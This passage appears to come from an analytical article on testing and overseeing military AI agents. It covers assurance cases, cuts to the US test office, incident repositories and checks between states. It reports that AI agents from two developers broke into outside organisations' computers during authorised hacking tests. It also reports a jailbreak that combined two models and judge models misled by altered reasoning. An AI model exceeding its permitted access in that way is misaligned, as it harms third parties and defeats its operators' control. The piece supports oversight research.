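| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | A supply plan and a strike plan may each be sound but assume different timetables |
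| An operator can supervise the system | The agent works faster and less predictably than the operator can follow |

The assumption about memory is probably the most awkward for armed forces, because their procedures call for new tests when somebody declares a change. In the naval scenario described earlier, the agent that maintains the map also passes its inferences to the next watch without distinguishing them from observations. An officer coming on duty may mistake the agent's guess about a submarine for a sonar contact. Because nobody has installed new software, the procedure does not prompt a new test.

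Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. They consider the argument the weak point. At the bridge, the claim might be that a planning agent never proposes a strike near a hospital, and the evidence might be 3,000 clean test runs. The argument is that conditions in the field resemble those in the tests. If the agent has since switched to a different map database, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

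The paper rejects claims that a whole system will behave well and identifies ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support.

| Narrower claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy for one stated role in stated conditions | Trials sampled from a declared set of missions and conditions |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if its final answer looks acceptable | Checks of every step and tool call |
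| The system checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules first | Trials in which a checker has to block forbidden actions |
| Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs of the same task, to establish the normal range |
| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and altered memories |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on a mistake, in time to matter | Tracing which summaries and decisions used the wrong item |
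| Tests of the whole system show how far it departs from tests of its parts, and why | Trials that vary how the agents are connected |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distorting those messages and recording the effects |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planting known faults |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only when agents work together | Long-term monitoring of the group |

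Research from outside the military shows why testers have to examine the whole assembly. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, a malicious user got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. Such assemblies are also hard to measure. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

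Checking every step of an agent's work would take far fewer resources if a second model judged it, but that model can also make errors. Its verdicts can change when testers reword the instructions without changing their meaning. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to deciding which runs a person should examine than to certifying a system.

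They also argue that testing has to continue in service. One method is to keep an unchanged copy of the certified system, run it on a sample of real inputs from time to time, and measure how far its answers differ from those of the system in use. Where evidence is unavailable, they want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and a date or condition on which approval expires. An expiry date is easy to add to a contract, and it would end approval for the naval agent that nobody thought to test again. But a commander might lose a tool during a battle, so someone would need the authority to extend the approval and would have to answer for doing so.

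The study has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- It covers public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.
- Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses without testing an agent.
- Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints or from other industries, and nobody has validated them in command and control.
- The paper does not assess how to show that an operator can supervise an agent, because that requires experiments with people.
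- The authors also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they found through personal contacts.

The conclusion that published methods do not support broad claims about agents seems sound, because it follows from what those methods assume. It is unclear how often an agent would behave differently in the field than in tests. The difference could be small for an agent that looks up supply regulations and large for one that retasks drones during a battle. The ten claims would be a reasonable checklist for judging any test results the Pentagon publishes for Agent Network.

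### Agents that went beyond their permission

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The developers had authorised the agents to attack only test targets. Richard and colleagues see the disclosures as a sign that testing still lacks agreed standards.

The incidents involved hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how often a military planning agent would exceed its orders. They do show that telling an agent to leave a system alone does not enforce that limit. If the agent has a working connection to the system, the limit holds only if the agent interprets the instruction correctly every time. Withholding the connection or key blocks access however the agent interprets its instructions.

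They also show that testers have to check their own equipment. An inspector who disconnects the approver's screen to see whether a weapon fires must first be certain that the weapon is a simulator. Before each trial, someone other than the agent's developers could try to reach an outside system from inside the test network. If that person succeeds, the trial should not begin.

### Who does the checking in the United States?

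Each American armed service has its own test teams. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them and judges independently whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff and would keep 46.

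Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Their findings, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises them, include these:

- The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By September 2025 the number had recovered to 45.
- The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later.
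- By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route.
- Its staff had gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare.

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so the fall from 265 to 173 overstates the loss of scrutiny. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults but did not identify a case of this. The fast-track figure is more worrying for AI, because software that changes every few weeks is a natural candidate for a fast route. The office's staff told the auditors that the services could use that route to avoid some legally required tests. According to GAO (2026), ending a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

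Hegseth has defended accepting more risk in buying weapons as a way to reduce risk in battle. He has a point, since troops who wait years for a thoroughly tested drone may die because they don't have it. But without thorough testing, troops discover faults in combat, when it is much harder to work out whether the software, the operator or the enemy caused a failure.

The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence policy act would also require the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would be unlikely to run tens of thousands of trials, so the new duty would have little effect without a larger budget.

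Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. The law requires it to publish its annual reports, but it has moved all of them, including old ones, behind a login that needs a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is real, and it also makes automatic classification of documents difficult. Yet the office could remove details of particular weaknesses and still publish how many trials it ran, how many failed and whether it judged the weapon effective. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation.

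The House Armed Services Committee's text would have the Pentagon list test facilities across the country, including those of universities and companies, and would allow it to set up regional test hubs. More facilities would make more trials possible, but would not make the people who interpret the results more independent.

### Learning from incidents

Both defence bills contain plans for reporting AI incidents. The Senate committee's repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's programme would identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems and vulnerabilities from development through operation, according to MeriTalk. Recording near misses, as the Senate committee proposes, would work well with the House committee's requirement to fix problems.

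Near misses are worth recording because serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly. Nobody kept records of the false information that NORAD's equipment transmitted before June 1980, so nobody could notice a pattern. A modern repository of near misses could include every strike recommendation that an officer rejected because the target was wrong, which would provide evidence about the software before a mistaken strike killed anyone.

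Getting people to report incidents is difficult. A unit that reports 50 incidents may be careless, or it may be more honest than a unit that reports none. If commanders hold the number against a unit, the reports will stop. Staff also cannot report what they did not notice, so a repository of reports will include many wrong labels but very few messages that the system wrongly discarded. Auditors have to find those by checking the discarded traffic.

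A separate U.S. Senate bill lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the matters that would require notice to the Pentagon. This would cover events like those of July 2026 if they revealed a national security risk that the Pentagon did not know about. None of these plans is law yet.

### Checks between states

An inspector from another country faces a much harder task. Arms-control inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, and a government cannot move a silo overnight. Software has nothing comparable to count, and a government could show an inspector one version in the morning and install another on the same computers that afternoon.

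Access to the code would be of limited help, because reading a trained model's millions of numbers does not reveal how it will classify a radar track. Governments also have good reason to refuse access, because anyone who can study a warning system closely enough to confirm that people control it can probably also learn how to deceive it.

States would also have to agree on what to inspect. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states share no definition of human control. Even the term for nuclear command systems has a much narrower meaning in China, where it refers mainly to software and applications, than in the United States. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording but list different equipment under it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify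 human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

Weaker measures could still provide some evidence. A government could declare, function by function, where it uses AI and which steps need a positive human action. A false declaration would be easy to write, but a defector, a leaked contract or a general's careless speech could contradict it. To write the declaration, the government's own officials would also have to find out what their systems do, which may be its most reliable benefit.

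A government could also commit to the software it has declared by publishing a hash of it, which reveals nothing useful about the code. If a crisis or accident were later investigated, the government could show the code to a few trusted inspectors, who would compute its hash and confirm that it matched the published one. They would then know that nobody had rewritten the code after the event, but not that this was the code running at the time.

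Exchanges between experts carry less risk, because they can discuss methods without revealing their countries' systems. American and Chinese officers could compare how they test operators for automation bias, or agree on what counts as a near miss in a warning system. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states try to identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. For example, two rivals might agree that a system that treats silence as consent is dangerous to both, even if neither will describe its own systems.

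Foreign observers could learn more by watching exercises. Suppose they watch a crew receive a simulated warning, confirm it with a second sensor, telephone a superior and turn their keys. The observers learn that this procedure exists, that the crew has practised it, and how long it takes. If the crew takes 11 minutes and the government claims it can respond in two, the observers have reason to suspect that another procedure exists.

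The exercise cannot show that no automatic mode exists, because the hosts choose what to run. A government could have staged a drill with human crews while Perimeter stood ready in another bunker. Staging would be harder if visitors could arrive unannounced and choose the crew, and they could also ask to see the approver's screen disconnected during a simulator drill. Few nuclear-armed states are likely to agree to that soon. It might be easier to start with ordinary air defence, where an inspection reveals less and allies who fly through each other's missile zones already have a reason to ask for one.
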